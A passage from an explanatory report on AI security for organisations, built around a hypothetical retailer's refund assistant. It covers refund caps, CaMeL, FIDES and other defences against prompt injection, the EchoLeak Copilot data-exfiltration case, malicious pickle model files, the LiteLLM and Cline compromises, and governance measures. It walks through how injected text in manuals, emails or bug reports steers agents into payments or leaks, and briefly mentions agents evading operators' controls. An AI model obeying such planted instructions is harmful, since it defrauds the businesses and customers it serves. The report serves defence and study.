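| Refund cap of $100 per account per month | The software rejects it | $100 |
| Per-customer permission: refunds only for the customer's own orders, up to the price paid | The software rejects it | $60 |
| Human check on refunds once an account's monthly total passes $100 | An employee reviews it | $100 if the employee rejects it, $5,100 if the employee approves it |
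| Per-customer permission and human check together | The software rejects it | $60 |

The cap has to cover a month's total, because otherwise the customer could ask for 50 refunds of $100. The per-customer permission works only if the software takes the account number from the customer's login, because an attacker could get the model to supply someone else's. The permission would also do less to limit a customer who had bought $5,000 worth of furniture and could get a full refund while keeping it.

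Unlike the other two, the human check sets no firm maximum on losses. It makes a large loss less likely, but how much less depends on the employee. A strict cap would also block legitimate refunds, such as one for a returned $900 sofa. The retailer would probably let the assistant refund up to $100 by itself and send larger requests to staff, with the per-customer permission applying to both.

With eight successful injections a year, a $100 cap would reduce the annual loss from $40,000 to at most $800, if each injection involved one account and attackers didn't respond by opening more accounts. The better-trained model would reduce the loss to about $5,200.

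Limits on each account don't restrict the total paid, however. If the blender's manual contained an instruction to refund everyone who asks about the product, the assistant could pay $60 each to 300 honest customers. That would cost the retailer $18,000 without breaking any of the rules in the table. A $2,000 daily limit on all automatic refunds would stop the payments after 33 customers and give staff a reason to investigate, although customers with genuine claims would have to wait.

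### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) goes further by controlling which data can influence an agent's actions. It builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan and act while another, with no access to tools, reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose an honest customer asks the assistant to refund a leaking blender if the warranty in the manual covers leaks.

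1. A privileged model reads the customer's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. The program will look up the order, fetch the manual, find out whether the warranty covers leaks and, if it does, refund the price. The model writes all this before anyone has opened the manual.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the manual in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
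3. The program passes the manual to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case yes or no.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the values and their tags and allows or denies the call. The retailer's policy might allow a refund only if the amount and the card number come from its own order records.

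An instruction in the manual to pay a stranger $5,000 can make the quarantined model give the wrong answer, but that model can only answer yes or no, so the worst result is a $60 refund that the customer wasn't entitled to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, in which outside text can affect which of the planned steps the program takes but can't add a new one.

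CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, which is reasonable for an employee's own assistant. But in customer support, the user may be the attacker. A dishonest customer could ask for a plan that refunds $5,000, so the retailer would still need its policy and its refund limits.

The protection can also fail when agents work together. Suppose the support assistant sends a summary of the manual to a second agent that writes emails. The second agent treats everything it receives as its user's request, so a line planted in the manual becomes a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the second agent separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

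### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which they divided among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no policies, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text out of the planning. Most of the improvement was in two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

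The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

Other researchers have tested CaMeL on the single-agent AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced attack success from 30.7% to zero but lowered task completion from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59 and also had a low attack success rate. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the others, although there was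 no attack. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a better model might fix.

The choice between CaMeL and a filter depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested both on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor reduced it to 7.5% and completed 90% of the tasks. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so they may come from as few as 40 cases. If they are roughly right, a company whose agent books meeting rooms would probably prefer the filter, while a bank whose agent transfers money might not accept even CaMeL's 2.5%.

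Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning, and their two strongest models did lose less. But some work is hard to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans had to allow for whatever might appear on the screen, so they needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

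The retailer is better placed than these averages suggest, because its assistant does only a few kinds of task and its programmers could write and test most of the plans themselves. Narrow tasks are also safer. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 13.9% of banking tasks when the user specified the task fully, and in 66.7% when the user left the choice of action to the agent.

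### FIDES and simpler designs

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. A label on each piece of data shows whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The agent sees trusted data directly, but FIDES hides untrusted data in variables. If the agent opens one of these variables, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

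Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without rules and none against FIDES. The basic agent completed about 84% of ordinary tasks, averaged over the four settings. Under the same rules as FIDES, it completed 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the rule-bound basic agent grew from 8 to 16 points.

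The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real organisation doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labels suppliers' manuals as trusted, the rules won't stop an instruction hidden in one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs that organisations can use without building a full tracking system. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

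| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misjudged |
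| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

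Two designs suggested for a customer-service chatbot are the action selector and context minimisation. With an action selector, the assistant might have four permitted actions, such as showing an order or starting a return. A hostile customer could then start a return but couldn't get the assistant to make a $5,000 payment. The assistant also couldn't help with any honest request its designers hadn't thought of.

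Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The support assistant has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer could comply by having staff approve refunds, or by limiting the assistant to answering questions. However, the rule doesn't distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one.

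### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, had all three of these properties in 2025. It could read a company's internal content, it processed emails from outsiders, and its replies could cause requests to outside addresses. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit this combination to extract internal data by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls the attack the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

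According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers got Copilot to retrieve data from outside the malicious email and send it where an attacker could read it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

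The Copilot case supports limits because each permission was reasonable by itself. An assistant that can't read company files is of little use at work, and office workers receive emails from outsiders all day. Under the rule that an assistant's privileges drop to those of the author of the text it is processing, Copilot would have lost access to the company's files while processing the outsider's email. But it also couldn't have used those files to draft a reply to a customer, which is one reason a company might buy it.

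### Rules and approvals in practice

CaMeL's policies are separate functions for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody reviews as a whole, and they recommend a shared policy language with reusable parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary. The retailer has only a few tools, but it would still have to decide, for example, whether to trust an address in a customer's email when sending a replacement.

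CaMeL also checks each tool call as it happens, which makes some rules hard to express, such as one that requires approval before a particular action. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines every path through a plan before running any of it. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules whose violations they expected CaMeL to miss, so the test shows that the extension works but not how often companies need it.

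Human approval avoids the need to write a rule for every case, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Suppose 25,000 of the retailer's 500,000 honest messages a year ask for a refund. Staff would review about 100 refunds each working day if they had to approve them all, but only about ten if they checked just those above $100 and one refund in ten exceeded that amount. Tallam and Miller propose a similar division for agents in general, in which read-only actions need just a basic check, changes within the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions such as payments need strong approval.

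Reviewers also need reliable information. If an employee sees only the assistant's summary, an attacker who has fooled the assistant can also influence the summary. The approval screen should therefore show the order, the price paid and earlier refunds directly from the retailer's records. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Neither Meta nor Tallam and Miller give a figure for how often people approve bad requests. The retailer could measure this by occasionally adding a fake request and recording whether staff reject it.

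### False answers

Limits on actions do little to stop an assistant from saying something false. If an attacker changes the returns policy from 30 days to 90, the assistant will repeat the false policy to customers without using a forbidden tool. The retailer must then either accept late returns or refuse customers who relied on the assistant's answer. When Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks, they left out those that only altered text, so FIDES's perfect result doesn't cover this case.

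False data can also lead an agent to take a permitted action for the wrong reason. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supplied false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL, which separates planning from data, reduced this to 25.0% without its policies and 23.1% with them.

Tallam and Miller suggest scanning every reply for suspicious links, planted commands and contradictions with the task before a user sees it. The scan might catch a strange web address, but it would have to compare the reply with a copy of the real returns policy that the attacker couldn't edit to catch the false one.

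## The case for ordinary security around the model

A $100 refund cap protects the retailer only while attackers can't change it. Someone with an administrator's password could raise the cap to $10,000, rewrite the returns policy or copy the customer database without sending the assistant a message. Similarly, an intruder who can edit the payments company's training records doesn't need to make 400 careful purchases.

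Supporters of conventional security argue that most exposure comes from familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and keys, interfaces open to the internet, misconfigured cloud services, unpatched software and untrusted downloads. Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the work of securing widely used software "really boring things" that people nevertheless have to do.

The best argument for this work is that one control can block many kinds of attack. A login system that rejects a stolen password stops the attacker whether they intended to poison data, steal the model or change the refund cap. Break-ins can also be very expensive. In the retailer's invented figures, halving the number of successful break-ins would save $80,000 a year, twice as much as a perfect defence against prompt injection. The argument is weaker for an organisation where break-ins cause a smaller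 share of the losses.

### Controls around the two systems

Authentication means checking who is making a request. Staff can log in with a physical security key, which a fake login page can't copy. Software agents need identities too, so the support assistant should have its own account in the payment software, with permission only to issue refunds. Programs often identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who copies it until someone revokes it. It is safer for the cloud provider to give the program a credential that soon expires.

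Programmers sometimes leave an organisation's keys in source code or settings files. It is safer to keep them in a secrets vault, which releases each key only to approved programs and records every request. If a programmer publishes a key by mistake, the organisation has to revoke it, because the code's history usually preserves the key even after the file is deleted.

Network separation limits what an intruder can reach from one compromised machine. The payments company's training database needs no internet connection, and the assistant's server needs to reach only a few addresses, such as those of the payment software and the model provider. Blocking all other outgoing connections makes it harder for malware to send stolen data to an attacker.

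Patching means installing corrected versions of software. A published fix helps attackers find the original flaw, so an organisation that delays installing it may be in more danger than before the fix came out. To know what needs patching, the organisation can keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every component and its version. An AI version of the list adds models and datasets. When staff learn that a package is malicious, they can search the list instead of every server.

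Logs record who signed in, what they asked the model and which tools the model used. The organisation should send copies to a separate system so that an intruder can't delete them. It should also keep secrets such as access keys out of the logs, since software that logs whole requests may include them.

### Model files that run code

Opening a trained model's file can install malware, even though the model is mostly numbers, because of how some software saves them. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions call named functions. A legitimate file might call a function that arranges the numbers into a table, but an attacker can make the file call one that runs operating-system commands and use it to download a malicious program. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone has given the model an input, and the model may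 then work normally.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous instructions, but scanners can miss them. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which malicious files got past the scanner because they weren't compressed in the usual way.

Safer formats such as safetensors remove the need to search a model file for dangerous instructions. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, size and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to call a function. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which the user still has to check like any other program.

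Signing model files, in the same way as the payments company signs its training data, addresses a different part of the problem.

| Problem | Signature | Format that can't run code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights on the download site | Reveals the change | No protection |
| A stranger takes over a developer's deleted account name and uploads a file with hidden code | Reveals the impostor, if the user has the real developer's key | Stops the code from running |
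| The developer unknowingly signs a file with hidden code | No protection | Stops the code from running |
| Poisoned training data has planted a backdoor | No protection | No protection |

An organisation therefore needs both, and neither replaces checking the training data.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets applications use many companies' language models through one interface. It often holds the access keys for all of those models. Programmers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software, about 15 to 20 million times a week.

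The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Akamai (2026) reports that the group had exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's project and stolen an access token about three weeks earlier.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that their build script installed whichever version of Trivy was newest, without checking its hash. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), add that all the stages of the build shared one environment, where any program could read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the attackers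 got these credentials through the poisoned version of Trivy.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. As Willison (2026) explains, 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so once the package was installed, the malicious code could run even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

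According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and other secrets in a machine's settings, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Endor Labs researchers cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* found that it also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across groups of machines, by starting a highly privileged program on every machine in the group. It could also install a program that kept checking for more software to download.

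The attack on LiteLLM was discovered because the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Callum McMahon of the company Futuresearch found the malicious code and reported it to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the first of 13 user reports arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and that PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

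LiteLLM says the packages used in the attack were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download figures support PyPI's estimate. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would get about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

Datadog correctly describes the packages as compromised releases of the real LiteLLM project, so checking the name wouldn't have helped. Orca Security mistakenly calls the attack typosquatting, which means publishing malware under a name similar to a real package's. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) says that the attackers got in through a "verified publisher badge", which conflicts with both LiteLLM's and PyPI's accounts.

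The number of victims is uncertain because one company's automated builds may download a package many times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. A domain could appear there because of a single employee's key, so the figure isn't a count of companies whose systems the attackers entered.

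A different control could have stopped or limited each step. PyPI and LiteLLM's managers recommend the controls for the first five steps, and the controls for the last two follow from how the malware worked.

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| TeamPCP stole Trivy's token | Workflows that outsiders can't trigger |
| LiteLLM's build installed the poisoned scanner | Accepting only a version with a known hash |
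| The scanner read the publishing credentials | Separate environments for scanning and publishing |
| The attackers uploaded the malicious releases | Credentials that expire soon after each release |
| Users installed the releases | Fixed versions with recorded hashes, or a waiting period for new ones |
| The malware collected secrets and sent them out | A secrets vault, and a block on unknown outgoing connections |
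| The malware spread to other machines | Least privilege for the account that runs LiteLLM |

Some evidence suggests that specifying exact versions protected users. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, specified exact versions of its components, and its users escaped the attack. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs took the newest version automatically. The rest specified a particular version and would have avoided the malware unless it was one of the two malicious versions.

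Organisations need to record a hash as well as a version label. TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy component to malicious code, so a project that relied on a label could still have received the malicious code. The hash must also come from a copy that someone already trusts. The attackers wrote both the malicious file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 and the package's own list of contents, and StepSecurity points out that the file's hash in that list was valid.

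Staying on an old version is also risky. Version 1.82.6, the last release before the attack, had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. Version 1.83.7 fixed it (LiteLLM, 2026). A company that stayed on 1.82.6 would have avoided the March malware but remained vulnerable to attack through this flaw. PyPI therefore suggests waiting about three days before installing ordinary updates, while scanning for vulnerabilities so that security fixes are installed sooner.

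The case supports the argument for ordinary security because the attackers reached a major AI component without attacking a model. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI, but that programs like LiteLLM are valuable to attackers because they hold so many keys. However, one case can't establish how much of the total exposure comes from such weaknesses.

### The October compromise

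LiteLLM adopted many of these controls after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the project signed its Docker images, used short-lived publishing credentials and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases. But on 21 October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's full investigation, which traced the attack to a leaked key, a simpler cause than the recently patched flaw the team first suspected. In May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal LiteLLM system. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the system and found a token belonging to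 an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave the attacker control of all the project's code, and from there they obtained two engineers' tokens.

Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's token to approve it. The release process then took code from a look-alike project, so the signature was valid even though the code was malicious. The attacker also deleted records of the process, which made the investigation harder.

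The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense.

The attacker in October depended on a key that nobody had revoked, a token with far more access than its task required and an approval rule that LiteLLM had just weakened. LiteLLM had worked on its controls for months, so the attack can be read as a failure of conventional security, but the controls might have stopped it if staff had applied them consistently. That is hard for any organisation to do with every key.

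Users who waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided both attacks, because PyPI removed the malicious packages within three hours each time. Waiting is easy, but it works less well if everyone does it. McMahon discovered the March attack because someone had installed the package straight away. If everyone waited, detection would depend on the researchers who scan new releases.

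### How widely organisations use these controls

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from Orca Security, which sells software for finding weaknesses in cloud systems. In the second quarter, it scanned the production systems of more than 1,200 organisations that use its platform. It found 104,390 alerts about vulnerabilities in AI packages that had a fix available, and 104,284 of them (99.9%) were still open.

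Orca benefits from alarming results, and its customers may not be typical. The 99.9% figure also depends on how Orca counts alerts. If it removes an alert from the total once a customer installs the fix, almost all the remaining alerts will be open no matter how quickly customers patch.

Orca's definition of an AI package is broad too. Its most common example is Pillow, a general image library, and 92.1% of AI users had a version of it with a known flaw. A flaw in how Pillow reads images may be harmless in a system that never opens images from outsiders. The finding suggests that organisations leave many fixes uninstalled, but it doesn't mean that attackers could break into 99.9% of AI systems.

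Orca also compared its results with those of its 2024 report.

| Vendor scan by Orca Security | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with at least one vulnerable AI package | 62% | 81% |
| AI vulnerability alerts with a publicly available exploit | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| OpenAI users with a key in an insecure place | 20% | 28.4% |
| Anthropic users with a key in an insecure place | 13% | 40% |
| Hugging Face users with a key in an insecure place | 35% | 24.9% |
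| Users of Amazon's SageMaker service who leave full administrator access on | 98% | 75.8% |

The last two rows show improvement. The increase in available exploits is so large that a change in the data or the method may explain part of it.

Temporary credentials still seem rare. Orca found that 94% of deployments of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, relied on keys. Orca also cites a 2026 survey by the training company SANS in which 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days. LiteLLM's master key remained valid for almost five months after someone published it.

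Tenable (2026), which sells security software, reports that 18% of organisations have AI identities with excessive privileges and that 86% host third-party code with critical vulnerabilities. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations can't see in real time what their AI systems are doing. That figure comes from a survey of more than 900 security leaders commissioned by Miggo Security, which sells this kind of monitoring.

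### Authorised users and documents

The main objection to relying on conventional security is that it checks who sends an input but not whether the input will mislead the model. A customer who has logged in can still send the support assistant a prompt injection. A supplier with permission to upload manuals can hide an instruction in one, add a valid signature and send it over an encrypted connection.

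According to Orca, the developers of the coding assistant Cline used an AI bot to sort problem reports on GitHub, where anyone could post one. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could take control of the bot by hiding an instruction in a report, then exploit weaknesses in the build system and its credentials to reach Cline's release process. An unknown attacker used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent on about 4,000 developers' machines in eight hours.

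Authentication would have helped little at the start, because the project wanted reports from the public. But the attacker had to do more than fool the bot to publish software. If the developers had kept the bot completely separate from the release system, the injection would probably have done much less damage.

Defenders of conventional security also reply that access controls limit who can try to mislead a model and how often. Suppose the retailer requires customers to log in and closes an account after five failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵), compared with 63% over 100 attempts. The limit works only if the retailer recognises the failed attempts and the attacker can't easily open another account.

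The reply is more convincing for a company's internal assistant, which only a few hundred employees are allowed to use, than for a public service. It is little help to the payments company, which must process purchases from anyone with a valid card, including the fraudster poisoning its training data.

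## The case for putting governance first

The retailer can cap refunds at $100 only because somebody knows the support assistant issues them. If the marketing team had connected a second assistant to the payment software without telling anyone, that assistant would have no cap and nobody would be monitoring it. People who put governance first argue that an organisation applies controls only where someone knows a system exists, owns its risk and can refuse its deployment.

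NIST wants cybersecurity governance to be central to all risk management, according to *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), its announcement of new draft guidance. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM argue the same about AI in particular in a report covered by Professional Security. Rebiah Bardot-Girard of AXA XL calls a practical inventory of AI systems "a fundamental starting point for resilience". Both firms have a commercial interest, since AXA XL pays fewer claims when its clients avoid losses and S-RM sells advice.

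The argument is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that $60,000 of the retailer's $200,000 annual exposure comes from systems on nobody's list. A control that halves the losses from every listed system saves $70,000, or 35% of the total instead of 50%. Even a perfect control couldn't save more than $140,000. If the control has no effect on unlisted systems,

reduction in exposure = share of exposure from known systems × effect of the control on them

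which here is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Finding the missing systems therefore makes every other measure more valuable. The same formula shows that a complete list with no controls behind it reduces exposure by nothing.

### Inventories and owners

An inventory lists the AI systems in use, with enough detail to show what an attacker could do through each one. The retailer's inventory might look like this.

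| System | Owner | What it can read | What it can do | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Head of customer service | Orders, manuals, customers' messages | Issue refunds | Model provider |
| Ranking of job applicants, a feature of the personnel software | Head of recruitment | Job applications | Decide who gets an interview first | Personnel software company |
| Sales forecast | Head of purchasing | Past sales | Suggest orders | None, built by staff |
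| Chatbot account that one buyer opened himself | Nobody | Whatever he pastes into it | Write text | A company the retailer has no contract with |

The second row is easy to miss, because the retailer bought personnel software and the AI came with it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, warns that suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing products, which makes an inventory hard to keep current. Some of the organisations interviewed for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology didn't know they were using AI.

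Network records can help an organisation find AI systems missing from its lists. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting traffic into four groups, according to whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated processes, the organisation's AI tools or outside. If an unlisted server sends text to a model provider every night, someone has probably built an AI system without reporting it.

An owner is a named person who answers for a system's risk and has the authority to switch it off. The October attack on LiteLLM, which relied on a leaked key that nobody had revoked, shows why a list needs owners. An owner with a deadline for revoking the key might have prevented the attack.

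### Approval before use

Approval is the point at which somebody can say no. Suppose the retailer's marketing team wants an assistant that emails customers.

1. The team describes what the assistant will read and do, names an owner and adds it to the inventory.
2. A reviewer estimates the worst damage it could cause. A tool that rewords public product descriptions might get approval the same day. One that reads customer records needs a full review.
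3. The reviewer checks the supplier.
4. A tester attacks the assistant, and the reviewer compares the result with a limit set beforehand, such as no leaked customer records in 500 attempts.
5. A manager who isn't responsible for marketing's sales targets approves it, refuses it or approves it with restrictions.
6. A new model, tool or data source sends the assistant back to step 2.

The last step matters because a system can become more dangerous after approval. An assistant approved to answer questions may gain the power to issue refunds a few months later. According to World Economic Forum figures cited by Professional Security, 64% of organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The figures don't show how thorough the assessments were, how often they led an organisation to reject a tool or whether anyone repeated them.

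In the supplier check, the reviewer asks where the training data came from, how the supplier tested the model and who will help during an incident. Megas and colleagues recommend checking all three, and reading the terms of service to see who owns the data and what the supplier may do with it. A supplier can answer honestly and still be compromised, as LiteLLM was, so the contract should also require the supplier to report incidents quickly.

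A duty to test makes testing a condition for release rather than an optional task. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo take few resources to run, but someone has to be responsible for running them after every change, and the release has to stop if the system fails.

### Audits and incident plans

An audit is a check on whether people follow the rules, done by someone who didn't build or run the system. For the support assistant, an auditor could take 25 refunds above $100 and look for the employee's approval of each. If staff skipped the approval on 10% of such refunds, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). If they skipped it on only 1%, the sample would catch the problem about 22% of the time. An auditor can also test whether controls work. Trying the keys that LiteLLM had marked for revocation would have shown that the master key still worked.

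An incident plan settles in advance who does what when an attack succeeds. Suppose a line planted in the blender's manual makes the assistant pay $60 each to ten customers an hour, and the retailer has no daily limit on refunds. If an employee on duty can switch off refunds after two hours, the loss is $1,200. If she has to wait for a manager's permission until Monday, 30 hours after the attack began, the loss is $18,000. The plan should also explain how to preserve the logs, restore the clean manual and reach the model provider at night.

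NIST is still adapting its standard advice on incidents to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports on a workshop where more than 400 participants stressed that responders need to know which systems are deployed and who is responsible for what across vendors. An inventory would meet the first need. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to let software suspend refunds automatically when they exceed a set rate.

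NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have separately issued ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. One, that staff should confirm they have contained the problem before an agent resumes work, would also suit the retailer.

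### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use for work without the organisation's approval. The buyer with his own chatbot account may only want help summarising a supplier's contract. But the retailer can't require a security key on his account, see what he pasted into it or close it when he leaves. If a thief takes over the account, the retailer probably won't find out.

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring this kind of use, has measured it among retailers. Professional Security reports these changes over a year.

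| Share of users | Previous year | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools managed by their organisation | 40% | 73% |
| Using personal AI tools | 70% | 44% |
| Switching between the two | 11% | 18% |

If all three rows describe the same group of people, the share using only personal tools fell from about 59% in the previous year (70 − 11) to 26% in the latest (44 − 18). Approved tools seem to be replacing unapproved ones, although Netskope's customers have bought software to manage AI use, so they may be ahead of other retailers.

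Netskope also found that regulated data, such as personal and payment details, made up 56% of the cases in which AI use broke retailers' data policies. Source code made up 20%, and passwords and API keys 16%. These percentages cover only the violations the software detected, and a retailer with no policy and no monitoring would report none.

A strict approval process can make shadow AI worse, and so can a ban. If the full review takes six weeks, an employee with a deadline may use a personal account on his phone, where the company can't see what he does. Offering an approved tool that does the job nearly as well gives staff less reason to evade the rules. The Netskope figures are consistent with this, though they don't show what caused the change.

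### What the main texts require

Four texts set out what governance of AI security should include. NIST's draft profile adds AI to the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework. It gives each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's project page now calls it the Cyber SI Profile, though the draft keeps the old name. ExecutiveGov explains that the name changed because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Public comment closed in January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing the comments in mid-November.

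The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223, so the code and the standard have largely the same content. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much shorter. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives.

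| Text | Data | Model | Security around it | Binding? |
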